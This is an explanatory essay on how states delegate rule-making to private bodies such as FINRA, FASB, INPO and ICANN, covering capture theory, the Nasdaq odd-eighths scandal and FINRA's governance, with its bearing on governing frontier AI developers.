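# How states have delegated rule-making to private bodies, and what that record says about frontier AI

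## What does it mean for a state to delegate rule-making to a private body?

A state delegates rule-making when it lets a private body write rules that bind an industry. US stockbrokers follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. US companies that sell shares to the public prepare their accounts using the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), and companies in many other countries use those of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). US nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates internet domain names, and until 2016 it did part of that work under a US government contract.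 In July 2026 proposals for a "FINRA for AI" reached the White House, so the record of these bodies now bears on how to govern the companies that train the most capable AI models.

### Two kinds of private authority

In *Rethinking Private Authority*, a study of a century of environmental rule-making, Jessica Green distinguishes delegated from entrepreneurial private authority. A private body has delegated authority when a state has given it the power to make rules and can in principle take that power back. It has entrepreneurial authority when it writes rules on its own initiative, without a state granting it the power to do so, and others choose to follow them.

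Film ratings are an everyday example of each. The United States film industry set up its rating system as a voluntary alternative to government censorship, and the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) runs it. Members of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big studios, agree to submit every film they release in theaters, but independent film-makers do not have to submit theirs. CARA notes that most theaters prefer to show rated films. A film-maker who releases a film without a rating breaks no law, though fewer theaters may show it.

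Video rating in Britain also began as a voluntary scheme. According to *The Video Recordings Act*, a history by the British Board of Film Classification, a run of violent videos alarmed the public in 1982, and the board began offering ratings to distributors. The major distributors took part, but smaller companies did not have to, so the titles that caused most concern stayed on the shelves. Parliament then made ratings compulsory and made it a crime to supply an unrated video. Section 4 of the *Video Recordings Act 1984* lets a minister designate "any person" as the rating authority, and the job went to the board. The board did much the same work in 1986 as in 1983, but a distributor who ignored it could now be prosecuted. The state also kept control over the arrangement. Parliament had at first left the board broad discretion, but in 1994 it spelled out the kinds of harm the board had to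 weigh, and in 2012 responsibility for rating most video games passed to another body.

### Why states delegate

Scholars most often cite expertise as the reason states delegate. *Global Private Governance* (Mattli and Büthe 2005), a study of how accounting standards get written, argues that a state that uses existing experts saves the cost of training its own and of keeping them up to date. Keeping experts up to date costs private firms less because they can also use the knowledge to improve their products, while a public agency can use it only to regulate. This second saving matters a good deal in accounting, because financiers keep inventing new instruments and career officials who take no part in those markets soon fall behind. Expertise also helps explain why people accept private rules. Green's chapter *A Theory of Private Authority* treats it as a main source of those rules' legitimacy.

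In 1938, the US Congress created the legal basis for associations of brokers to regulate their own members. Cost to the taxpayer was a major consideration. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) quotes congressional committees' warning that year that direct regulation would require more branch offices, "a large increase in the expenditure of public funds" and a rigid code of business conduct. Congress also thought that people in the trade could often act faster than a remote agency. A private body could also go beyond the law by holding its members to "just and equitable principles of trade", a standard above the SEC's own minimum.

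A national agency is also limited because its authority largely stops at the border. As companies listed their shares in several countries, firms and investors asked for accounting rules that would let them compare one company with another, and the IASB, modeled on the American board, began work in April 2001. But Mattli and Büthe point out that governments have no global equivalent of the tools they use to correct a private body at home.

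Politicians may also delegate to escape blame. In Mattli and Büthe's formal model, a politician gets credit from people who like a rule and blame from people who dislike it, and both shrink as the politician becomes more distant from the visible exercise of regulation. The politician gains by delegating when blame falls faster than credit. Accounting fits this description because a decision about how to report a cost usually leaves some group worse off and angry. A politician who delegates for this reason has little interest in strong oversight afterwards, since a visible power to review the body's decisions would bring the blame back.

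### The principal–agent problem

Economists call the party that hands over a task the principal and the party that performs it the agent. No principal can write a contract that covers every situation or watch everything the agent does, so the agent has some room to follow its own interests. In delegated rule-making, the principal is usually a supervising agency, the public body that can approve, reject or replace the private body's rules.

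The problem is worse when an agency delegates because it lacks expertise, since it will also lack the expertise to judge the result. Mattli and Büthe similarly conclude that a right to comment on a draft rule does little for people who cannot follow its technical content.

A private agent also tends to have a second principal, because it already answered to members, owners or funders before the state gave it the task. Suppose companies want a rule at 0 on a scale from 0 to 10, investors want it at 10, and the state, balancing the two, wants 5. A public agency may miss 5, but its errors have no reason to lean in either direction unless one side out-lobbies the other. A private board that answers to both the companies and the state will tend to settle between 0 and 5. In Mattli and Büthe's account, where it settles depends largely on who funds the board and who provides its technical knowledge.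 When the public turns against business, a board that wants to keep its freedom may also move toward the state's position, often by opening up its procedures before anyone forces it to.

This prediction gives the direction of the tilt but not its size. Mattli and Büthe concede that industries can also win over public agencies and that strong professional norms can keep people independent. Former partners in corporate law firms, for example, often make quite independent judges.

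The history of US securities regulation gives the theory some support. After scandals on the American Stock Exchange, the SEC ran a large inquiry, the Special Study, from 1961 to 1963. The Special Study concluded that self-regulating bodies naturally tend to protect their member firms, and that their regulatory work falters without the "pointed stimuli" of a vigilant Commission. Yet in 2004 the SEC judged that the system had on the whole served investors well. The SEC was itself responsible for the system it was judging, so its criticism probably deserves more weight than its praise.

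### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when a regulated industry causes a lasting shift in rules or enforcement away from the public interest and toward its own. Much of the modern debate goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper, but readers have associated it with him ever since.

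Stigler started from the fact that only the state may lawfully coerce. An industry can profit from that power through cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or price-fixing. Established firms generally prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler explained US oil import quotas this way. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

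He also tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads disliked them most where rail journeys were short. States did set lower limits where the average rail haul was shorter, and higher limits where farmers owned more trucks and the roads were better. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

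Results of this kind show that the rules matched somebody's interests, but not that the railroads obtained them. Stigler did think the railroads' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, which set a lower limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations than for trucks that served one. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

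Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue more broadly that scholars diagnose capture far too easily. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so scholars who look for winners nearly always find some. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only one interested lawyer's prediction.

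Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three pieces of evidence:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with intent, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Motive alone does not meet the third requirement, and neither does the fact that firms gained.

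They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rules, or replacing both the rules and the agency entirely. In Stigler's examples capture produced more regulation, but firms can also work to weaken rules or enforcement. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and regard it as the main source of alarm in recent decades.

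Few cases could pass this test cleanly. A review in the New Rambler Review, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline business, may be the closest to a proven case, but even there they find the industry's own part hard to prove. The test is also hard to apply to private rule-makers because it requires a shift, and an industry that founded its own regulator may have tilted the rules from the start, leaving no earlier, better rules for comparison. The most usable baseline is then often a draft that the body published before companies objected, or a request from the supervising agency that the body resisted. Where neither exists, a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that it did not happen.

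### Four forms of delegation

The cases differ in how much power the state handed over and on what terms. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. A standard-setter has a narrower role. It is a private board that writes technical standards, which a regulator then recognizes or makes binding.

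| Form | Case | The state's part |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised SRO | FINRA | Federal law obliges brokers to join an SRO, and the SEC supervises it |
| Recognized standard-setter | FASB and IASB | Public regulators give the standards legal force; in the US the SEC keeps final authority |
| Industry inspector beside a regulator | INPO | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets and enforces the legal requirements, while INPO runs its own inspections |
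| Contract later ended | ICANN | The US government supervised part of the work by contract and let the contract lapse in 2016 |

INPO is only partly a case of delegation. Nuclear operators created it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its standards began as entrepreneurial private authority. It is included here because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has come to rely on some of its work, such as accrediting training programs. It is therefore better evidence of why competitors might agree to police one another than of how a state controls a private rule-maker. ICANN started with a government contract and carried on without one, the opposite direction from the British film board.

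Seven questions help to establish who controls a body of this kind, whatever its legal form:

1. Who drafts the rules? Drafting takes technical knowledge, and the people who supply it shape the result.
2. Who can veto or rewrite them? A power that the supervising agency holds on paper may differ from one that it uses.
3. Who sits on the board? The number of public governors matters here, meaning members who have no material business tie to the industry.
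4. Who pays? A body that lives on fees from its members has reason to keep them content.
5. What is the sanction? It can be anything from expulsion from the trade to a poor mark that only colleagues see.
6. What is published? Outsiders cannot check inspections or votes that stay secret.
7. Who hears appeals? A firm may have recourse to a public agency or a court, or only to the body that punished it.

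### What a frontier AI safety rule is

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier AI safety rule is a requirement on such a company meant to prevent serious harm from those models. The simplest example is a required test before release. A developer might have to measure how much a new model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon and, if the result exceeds a set threshold, delay release until better safeguards are in place. Somebody must decide which models the rule covers, how to run the test, where to set the threshold, and what happens to a developer that fails or skips the test. A legislature could settle the coverage and the penalty in a statute. The test method and the threshold are harder to fix in law because they need revision as models improve and because the companies being tested hold much of the relevant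 knowledge.

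## How does FINRA write and enforce rules for brokers under government supervision?

US stockbrokers have worked under privately written rules since 1939, when dealers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Congress sets the aims by statute, the association writes the detailed rules and punishes members who break them, and the SEC must approve most of those rules. FINRA took over this work on July 30, 2007, when the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange combined the operations that regulated their member firms, according to a 2008 SEC order. FINRA now supervises more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 brokers. The system's best-documented failure dates from the NASD years.

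### The Maloney Act

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to police their own members under SEC supervision. Much trading took place outside the exchanges, in the over-the-counter market, where dealers quoted prices to one another directly. The Maloney Act of 1938 amended the 1934 Act to extend the same arrangement to these dealers, allowing an association of dealers to register with the SEC and regulate its members.

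Firms did not have to join at first, but they had a strong reason to. Congress let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out paid the same prices as the public. Some firms stayed out anyway, and for years the SEC regulated them directly. In 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act, Congress ended that option and required almost every broker that deals with the public to join. Expulsion is now a serious penalty because membership is compulsory.

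The statute also limits the association's power. According to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD and the Nasdaq market, the rules must aim to prevent fraud and protect investors. They may not discriminate unfairly among customers or dealers, fix minimum profits, or regulate matters unrelated to the Act. The association must give members a fair procedure before it disciplines them.

### From a staff draft to a binding rule

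FINRA generally forbids brokers to show customers projections of how an investment will perform. It has been trying to loosen this rule, and the attempt shows how FINRA usually changes its rules.

FINRA's staff write the first draft of a rule. They can ask FINRA's 12 advisory committees to comment on it, and they often publish a notice inviting comments from anyone. FINRA drew on feedback from member firms, industry groups and investors before its board voted in September 2025 to replace its day-trading rules, including the $25,000 minimum that frequent traders had to keep in their accounts. In June 2025, the board had approved a separate change that would let a firm show projected returns if it had a reasonable basis for its assumptions, adopted suitable policies and gave customers specified information.

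A board vote does not make a rule binding. FINRA must file the text with the SEC and explain its purpose and legal basis. Section 19(b) of the Exchange Act then sets a timetable for the SEC:

| What the SEC must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Send a notice of the proposal for publication | 15 days after filing |
| Approve the rule, disapprove it, or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it | 45 days after publication, or up to 90 if the SEC gives reasons or FINRA agrees |
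| Decide, if it has opened proceedings | 180 days after publication, or up to 240 if the SEC gives reasons or FINRA agrees |

If the SEC misses a deadline, the statute treats the rule as approved. In one case, FINRA filed a proposal on underwriting terms and private placements on January 22, 2026, and the SEC published its *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) five days later. The SEC issued a further release on the proposal on April 23, after the first 45 days but within the 90-day limit.

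Anyone may comment once the SEC has published its notice. FINRA replies to critics itself and decides what to amend, and the SEC judges the amended text. On the projections rule, FINRA answered comments and filed changes on June 30, 2026, and the public had until July 28 to comment on the new version. By then, more than a year had passed since the board's vote.

The legal test favors FINRA, because the SEC must approve a proposed rule that is consistent with the Exchange Act, even if SEC staff would have written a different one. FINRA's staff therefore choose which problems to address and write the draft that others debate.

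Some rule changes, including changes to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them. One charge was already in effect when the SEC announced it in May 2026, two weeks after the filing. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days of the filing and put it through the ordinary process.

### The SEC's powers over FINRA

The SEC can also change FINRA's rules without waiting for a filing. Section 19(c) lets it "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organization, after public notice and comment. It has seldom used this power. In 1988 it did so to make exchanges protect shareholders' voting rights, but a federal appeals court struck down the measure two years later because it intruded too far into companies' internal affairs. More often, SEC staff raise objections while reviewing a filing, and FINRA amends or withdraws it.

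A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal first within FINRA, to the National Adjudicatory Council. In 2016, according to the SEC, this council had 14 members, half of them from the industry. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce a penalty but not increase it, and after that to a federal appeals court. The brokerage Alpine Securities had challenged FINRA's power to put a firm out of business before any public agency had looked at the case. FINRA recently changed the timing of its heaviest penalties so that an expulsion does not take effect until the SEC has had a chance to review it. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Tweak Aligns Penalties With FINRA Rules* (2026) describes an exchange copying the change.

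The SEC can discipline FINRA as well. Section 19(g) requires a self-regulatory organization to obey its own rules and enforce them against its members. Under section 19(h), the SEC can censure an organization that fails to do so, limit its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. It can also remove the organization's officers and directors. Revocation is hard to imagine because the SEC would immediately have to find someone else to supervise thousands of firms.

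### Who runs FINRA and who pays for it

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people. Ten seats go to the industry and one to FINRA's chief executive, which leaves 11 to 14 for public governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public ones. FINRA's list of governors shows that the current chair comes from the brokerage Raymond James.

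A public governor may have spent a career in finance, because FINRA's test is about present business ties and retired people can pass it. The current group includes a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, a former head of Ontario's securities regulator, and a former director of the SEC's trading division.

In *FINRA Governance Review*, a report for the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), Stoltmann and Edwards (2017) reported that six of FINRA's 13 current and recent public governors appeared to have conflicts of interest. One was co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund, and another was a former industry governor whom FINRA had since relabeled as public. PIABA's members earn their living by suing brokers on behalf of investors, and its count depends on treating jobs elsewhere in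 finance as ties to the brokerage industry. The relabeled governor's earlier industry seat is stronger evidence of a conflict.

FINRA gets most of its money from its member firms, through charges on their revenue, their brokers and their trades. Depending on members for money could make it too lenient with them, but it also keeps the fines it collects, which could just as easily tempt it to punish too much.

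For FINRA, the seven questions about who controls a private rule-maker have these answers:

| Question | FINRA |
|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules? | FINRA's staff, with advice from committees |
| Who can veto or rewrite them? | The SEC, which must approve most rules in advance and can amend any of them |
| Who sits on the board? | Public governors outnumber industry governors; the chief executive has a separate seat |
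| Who pays? | Mainly the member firms |
| What is the sanction? | Fines, suspension, and a bar or expulsion that ends a broker's or firm's business with the public |
| What is published? | Rules, disciplinary decisions and brokers' records; examination reports on firms stay confidential |
| Who hears appeals? | A council within FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court |

FINRA is tightly supervised on paper, but the SEC already held almost all the same powers in the early 1990s, when FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed badly.

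### Nasdaq's missing odd eighths

In 1971 the NASD founded Nasdaq, an electronic market that it both owned and regulated. Dealers called market makers posted a bid, at which they would buy, and a higher ask, at which they would sell, for each stock they traded. The inside spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask from any dealer. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers and some had more than fifty, so economists expected competition to keep the spread narrow.

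US share prices then generally moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) examined quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths (one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths and seven-eighths). Quotes for comparable stocks on the New York and American exchanges used the full range of eighths. Christie and Schultz could not explain the difference by trading volume or other features that normally affect spreads, and raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

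The habit cost investors money because when dealers quote only in quarters of a dollar, the spread between the best bid and the best ask is at least 25 cents. At that spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares at the ask and immediately sold them at the bid would lose $250, compared with $125 if the spread were one-eighth of a dollar. Large institutions could often negotiate a better price, but people who traded 1,000 shares or fewer generally had to accept the quoted price.

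The SEC's investigators attributed the lack of undercutting among so many dealers to the way orders reached them. A market maker usually filled its own customers' orders itself, at the best price shown on Nasdaq, even when a competitor had posted that price. Many also paid other brokers to send them orders, which they filled on the same terms. A dealer who posted a better price would therefore win few new customers, and every dealer in that stock, including the one who posted the price, would earn less on each trade.

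The SEC obtained data on individual dealers' quotes, which Christie and Schultz had lacked, and found the convention behind the pattern. Dealers quoted only in even eighths when their own bid and ask were at least three-quarters of a dollar apart, and could use any eighth when the spread was narrower. Before May 1994, more than 80% of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier followed this convention. Among the 100 most active, about two-thirds had dealer spreads that wide, and dealers in those stocks used odd eighths less than 1.6% of the time.

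Traders enforced the convention on one another. Senior traders taught it to juniors as the professional way to quote, and anyone who broke it might get angry phone calls or find that other firms refused to trade with them. One trader told the SEC that such calls had worked on him early in his career because he "wanted to be accepted".

The strongest evidence against an innocent explanation came from Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. Prices in many markets cluster on round numbers, but the same dealers, trading the same stocks on Instinet, used odd and even eighths almost equally. About 85% of the quotes they placed there were better than the best price on Nasdaq. An Instinet quote did not change the price at which dealers had to serve the public, so they had no reason to object when a competitor posted a narrow quote there.

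Publicity also moved prices faster than any change in the market could have. Newspapers reported the study in late May 1994. Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths heavily within a day or so, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Justice Department antitrust investigators found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but dealers paid about $1.03 billion to settle a class action by investors.

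### Dealers inside the regulator

By 1990 the NASD had information that pointed to the convention and to retaliation against firms that broke it, but it did not investigate properly. The NASD's structure gave market makers a lot of influence, and the SEC partly blamed that influence for the failure to investigate.

Member firms always had a majority on the board. Committees held much of the daily authority, and a Trading Committee made up largely of market makers drafted the trading rules. In 1995 a review that the NASD had commissioned from former senator Warren Rudman called it "quite literally, a traders' committee". In each region, a committee elected by local firms decided which disciplinary cases to bring, judged them and ruled on applications from new competitors. Some traders who served on NASD committees told the SEC that they had made or received calls about quotes that broke the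 convention.

The SEC's 1996 order, Release 34-37538, describes how the NASD's enforcement had failed. Market makers had to trade at the prices they posted, but many repeatedly refused. They also had to report trades within 90 seconds but often reported late, which hid information from other traders. The NASD did too little about either problem. It also made some membership applicants meet criteria that were not in its rules. Some member firms complained that it had singled them out for discipline because market makers disliked the way they traded.

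This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's demanding test of capture. The NASD's own written rules provide the baseline that the test needs, because the NASD had promised to enforce them and did not. The investigation also produced direct evidence of what dealers did, from hundreds of witnesses and thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls. The evidence of intent is weaker. The SEC showed that dealers influenced the NASD and that enforcement suffered, but much of that influence came with committee seats that the NASD's bylaws had given dealers all along. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings.

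The SEC, the supervising agency, had missed the problem too. It conceded in a speech about the case that it had not "emerged unscathed", because some of the misconduct had happened while it was supervising. Two academics found the problem in price data, and neither regulator had acted on it. Lawsuits and newspaper reports helped build pressure for action before the SEC opened its formal inquiry in the fall of 1994.

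### The 14 undertakings

On August 8, 1996, the SEC censured the NASD. It imposed no fine, because the NASD had committed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The NASD also agreed to 14 undertakings, most of which corresponded to failures the investigation had exposed.

| Failure | What the NASD undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Members controlled the board and committees | Give at least half the seats on its boards and on the main committees to independent public and non-industry members (1) |
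| Dealers decided whom to prosecute and whom to admit | Put regulation in a separate subsidiary (2); have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary cases (3); let staff alone decide what to investigate and which firms to admit (4); apply uniform standards for access (5) |
| Surveillance was poor | Build an audit trail that follows each order from the first contact with the customer (7); improve checks on order handling, trade reports and the duty to honor quotes (8–10) |
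| Dealers discouraged price competition | Ban coordinated quotes and retaliation (11); act against anticompetitive conventions and harassment (12); change a rule that gave dealers a reason not to narrow their spreads (13) |
| Nobody independent checked the NASD's own work | Set up a strong internal audit staff that reports to a mostly non-industry committee (6); hire an outside consultant to report on progress (14) |

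The first undertaking required non-industry members to hold half the seats, a lower bar than people sometimes report. After the Rudman review, the NASD had already given them a majority on its main board and half the seats on the boards of its two subsidiaries. The fourth undertaking may have mattered more, because it took individual cases away from people whose competitors and colleagues were under investigation.

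Investors' costs fell after the scandal, but only partly because of governance reform. In 1997 the SEC introduced rules that it had written itself, without waiting for the private body to propose them. The rules required dealers to display customers' orders that improved on the dealer's price, and they brought better prices from private systems such as Instinet onto the public screen. In *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (1999), Michael Barclay and colleagues found that spreads fell by about 30% after the change.

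### Madoff, Stanford and repeat offenders

Two frauds came to light within months of each other in 2008 and 2009. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, had run a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. FINRA and the NASD had regularly examined the brokerage where he ran it. Allen Stanford had used a brokerage to sell about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua.

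FINRA set up a committee, chaired by Charles Bowsher, a former head of the US government's audit office, to review its own part in the Stanford and Madoff frauds. The committee reported in September 2009 that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given the NASD credible warnings of a possible fraud at Stanford. Staff had held back partly because they doubted that Stanford's certificates were securities, and the NASD had no authority over them if they weren't. The committee was less critical of FINRA over Madoff. He had run his fraud through an investment advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority, though FINRA's examiners had come across several facts that they should have pursued.

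These cases are poor evidence that a public agency would have done better. The SEC did have authority over investment advisers, and its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's operation since 1992 without uncovering the fraud. SEC examiners in Texas had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. The cases better support a narrower criticism of FINRA, that a body whose powers cover one kind of firm may stop investigating at the limits of those powers, even when the suspicious money passes through a firm it examines.

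Ordinary misconduct offers a broader test than two famous frauds. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They defined misconduct to include customer complaints that ended in a payment, penalties from regulators and dismissals for wrongdoing.

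About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offense, but 44% of those who did found work elsewhere in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed many advisers with records. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly residents and in counties with fewer college-educated residents.

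The study has no comparison group of brokers under a different regulator, so it cannot show whether FINRA is stricter or laxer than a public agency would be. Some of the recorded settlements may involve no wrongdoing. The findings are still awkward for FINRA, which holds the data, decides who may work in the industry and can bar people from it. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing records detailed enough for outsiders to do this research.

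FINRA runs the arbitration system in which most customers must bring claims against brokers. Both sides receive the same randomly generated list of arbitrators and can strike names from it. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), Egan, Matvos and Seru analyzed about 9,000 cases and found that arbitrators who favored the industry were 40% more likely to get a case than those who favored customers. Some arbitrators consistently award customers less than others do, and brokerage firms learn who they are because they go to arbitration repeatedly. Because the list is random, FINRA is unlikely to have steered the choice, so the difference probably comes from the firms' greater experience. FINRA could reduce it by giving both sides less say over who hears the case. PIABA also complains that brokers leave millions of dollars in awards unpaid.

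### The 2026 proposal for an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry have more seats on its board than the public. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA's bylaws now permit a board of 16 to 25 members. The proposal would change that range to 13 to 20, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, and the largest would have ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive.

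Industry governors could also hold majorities on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and a public chair. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

Because the public share would fall below half, FINRA needs relief from the first of the 1996 undertakings and is applying to the SEC for it separately. It mainly argues that circumstances have changed, because the NASD owned Nasdaq, the market whose dealers it regulated, and gave it up in 2006. FINRA adds that professional staff now control enforcement decisions, and that internal audit and SEC oversight would continue. It expects the smaller board to work more efficiently, draw on more industry expertise and include firms with a wider range of sizes and business models.

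The sale of Nasdaq removed one serious conflict, but the SEC also found in 1996 that dealers had influenced admissions and discipline. An industry can want lenient enforcement whether or not its regulator owns a market. FINRA's better defense is the independence of its staff. FINRA's application concerns only the undertaking on boards and committees, so the undertaking that reserves individual cases for staff would remain in force.

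Boards rarely decide individual cases. They set budgets, choose the chief executive and vote on rules, and a change in the majority could affect all of these without anyone interfering in an investigation. The nominating committee may matter most, because if industry governors controlled it, they would have the most say in choosing the public governors who are meant to balance them. The dispute over who counts as "public" shows how much discretion they would have in that choice.

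Critics had been pressing for a change in the opposite direction. In April, PIABA's *FINRA One Pager* (2026) asked Congress to shrink the board, give the public a majority and have the governors publicly appointed. It cited Hester Peirce, a former SEC commissioner, who had said that FINRA lacks the mechanisms that make government regulators answerable to Congress, the president and the public. Her point applies to either kind of board, since the board itself appoints even the present public governors.

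The NASD's record does not settle the argument, because it ignored the quoting convention when members held the majority and the warnings about Stanford when they did not. The SEC issued its notice of the proposal on November 10, 2026. Under section 19(b), it must approve the change, reject it or open proceedings by about the end of December, unless it extends the deadline. If it uses every extension, the decision could come as late as July 2027.

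## How did private boards come to write accounting rules, and what happens when companies object?

A company's reported profit depends partly on the rules for counting it. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the rules for when a sale becomes revenue, how fast a machine loses value, and what a bond is worth when nobody is buying. Unlike FINRA, it cannot fine or expel anyone, and its members do not work for the companies that follow its rules. Companies that dislike a rule have therefore often complained to politicians.

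### Why the SEC relies on private boards

Congress gave the SEC power over public companies' accounting methods in 1933 and 1934, but the SEC left most of the rule-writing to accountants. In 1938 the SEC announced that it would presume a company's accounts misleading if the methods used to prepare them lacked "substantial authoritative support". The accountants' professional body, now called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set out to provide that support. Its Committee on Accounting Procedure issued 51 bulletins between 1939 and 1959.

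The committee's members worked part-time and had few staff. The SEC intervened actively in their deliberations, according to Zeff's *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (2021). The committee lost support because it could not settle the hardest questions. Zeff's *Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* (2001) lists accounting for changing prices as one of them. The committee often let companies choose between methods, so two similar companies could report quite different profits.

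In 1959 the AICPA replaced the committee with an Accounting Principles Board, whose members also kept their outside jobs. In 1962 Congress created a tax credit for companies that bought equipment. Companies wanted to count the whole credit as profit in the year of purchase. The board told them to spread it over the life of the equipment, but several of the largest accounting firms refused to comply, the SEC allowed both methods, and the board dropped the requirement in 1964. When the board tried again to require this in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose. Zeff recalls in the Corridor Business Journal's *Expert to discuss how politics sway accounting standards* that the legislation stopped the board from doing anything.

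FASB began work in 1973 and was designed to address some of these weaknesses. Its members work full-time and give up their previous jobs, and a separate body, the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF), appoints them. In December 1973 the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as authoritative unless it decided otherwise.

The SEC has rarely used that exception. In 1978, after smaller oil producers objected, it declined to enforce a FASB standard that would have made oil companies write off the cost of dry wells immediately. The SEC (2003) described such refusals as rare and said that it does not dictate the outcome of FASB's projects. FASB's standards take effect without the SEC's approval, whereas most of FINRA's rules need that approval first.

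### The legal conditions and the compulsory fee

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after using misleading accounts to hide its debts. Congress responded with the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), which for the first time put conditions on private accounting boards into law. Under section 108, the SEC may recognize a board's standards only if the board:

- is a private entity with trustees who serve the public interest
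- has a majority of trustees who are not with an accounting firm, and have not been for the past two years
- gets its money through the fee in section 109
- can act promptly, by majority vote, on new accounting problems
- considers changes in business and whether to bring its standards closer to international ones

The SEC must also judge that the board can improve financial reporting and protect investors. In April 2003 it decided that FASB and the FAF met the conditions.

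The law limits how many trustees may be auditors, but not how many may come from the companies whose profits the standards measure. The SEC has had to use informal pressure instead. In 1996 the FAF agreed with the SEC to add trustees who had no special interest in the results. Since 2003 the SEC has expected the FAF to consult it before appointing trustees or board members, though the FAF still makes the final choice.

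Before the Act, the FAF raised money by selling publications and asking companies and accounting firms for donations, so it depended partly on people who might dislike its standards. Section 109 instead requires public companies to pay a yearly support fee in proportion to their market value. The SEC reviews the fee, which cannot exceed the board's recoverable expenses. CFO Dive (2026) reported that 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, an average of just under $5,000 each. The total fell to $32.8 million in 2025 and by another 11% in 2026, when FASB's budget was $55.3 million. Income from publishing and investments helps cover the difference.

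### How FASB makes a standard

1. Companies, investors, auditors or the SEC's staff ask FASB to deal with a problem. FASB's staff study it, and the board votes on whether to take it up.
2. The board debates the options in public meetings, using papers that its staff have written. For a difficult subject, it may first publish a discussion paper.
3. It publishes an exposure draft, which is the full text of the proposed standard, and invites comments. The comment letters are public.
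4. It may hold round-table meetings with critics and supporters.
5. Staff analyze the responses, and the board debates the proposal again in public. It can change the text, publish a new draft or drop the project.
6. Members vote. A simple majority is enough, and members who disagree publish their reasons with the standard.
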